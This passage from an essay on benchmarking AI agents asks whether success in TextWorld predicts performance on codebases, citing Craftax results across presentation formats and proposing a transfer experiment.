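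| Situated awareness | trying to take a carrot that is already in the inventory | reading a file that the agent has just deleted |
| Strategic action | wandering through rooms it has already searched | making sensible small edits while losing track of the overall goal |

The parallels are convincing as descriptions, since agents do make all of these mistakes in both settings. Anyone designing a test of agents would want to look for them. But the examples don't show that a model which avoids stale references in a kitchen will also avoid them in a large codebase, and Cui and colleagues don't measure this.

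There is some reason to expect that success in TextWorld often won't carry over to other games and tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol play Craftax, a survival game, and showed it the game in three ways. It earned an average of 11.4% of the maximum reward with a grid of characters, 3.7% with images, and 0.3% with the game's original text descriptions. Each average covers only five runs, but the rules, goals and model were the same throughout. If changing the presentation of one game can make this much difference, success in a kitchen described in short English sentences is a weak basis for predicting how an agent will do with a codebase or a website.

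Researchers could test directly whether success carries over by running the same models, with the same scaffold, on several hundred newly generated TextWorld houses and on a set of long programming tasks, and counting the same kinds of failure in both. They would need to check whether a model's errors in the houses predict its errors in the code better than a general measure of its ability does, since even scores on Simon Says would rank the strongest models above the weakest. The houses would have to be harder than the ones in TALES, with longer quests and steps that interfere with each other, or the best models would all tie again.
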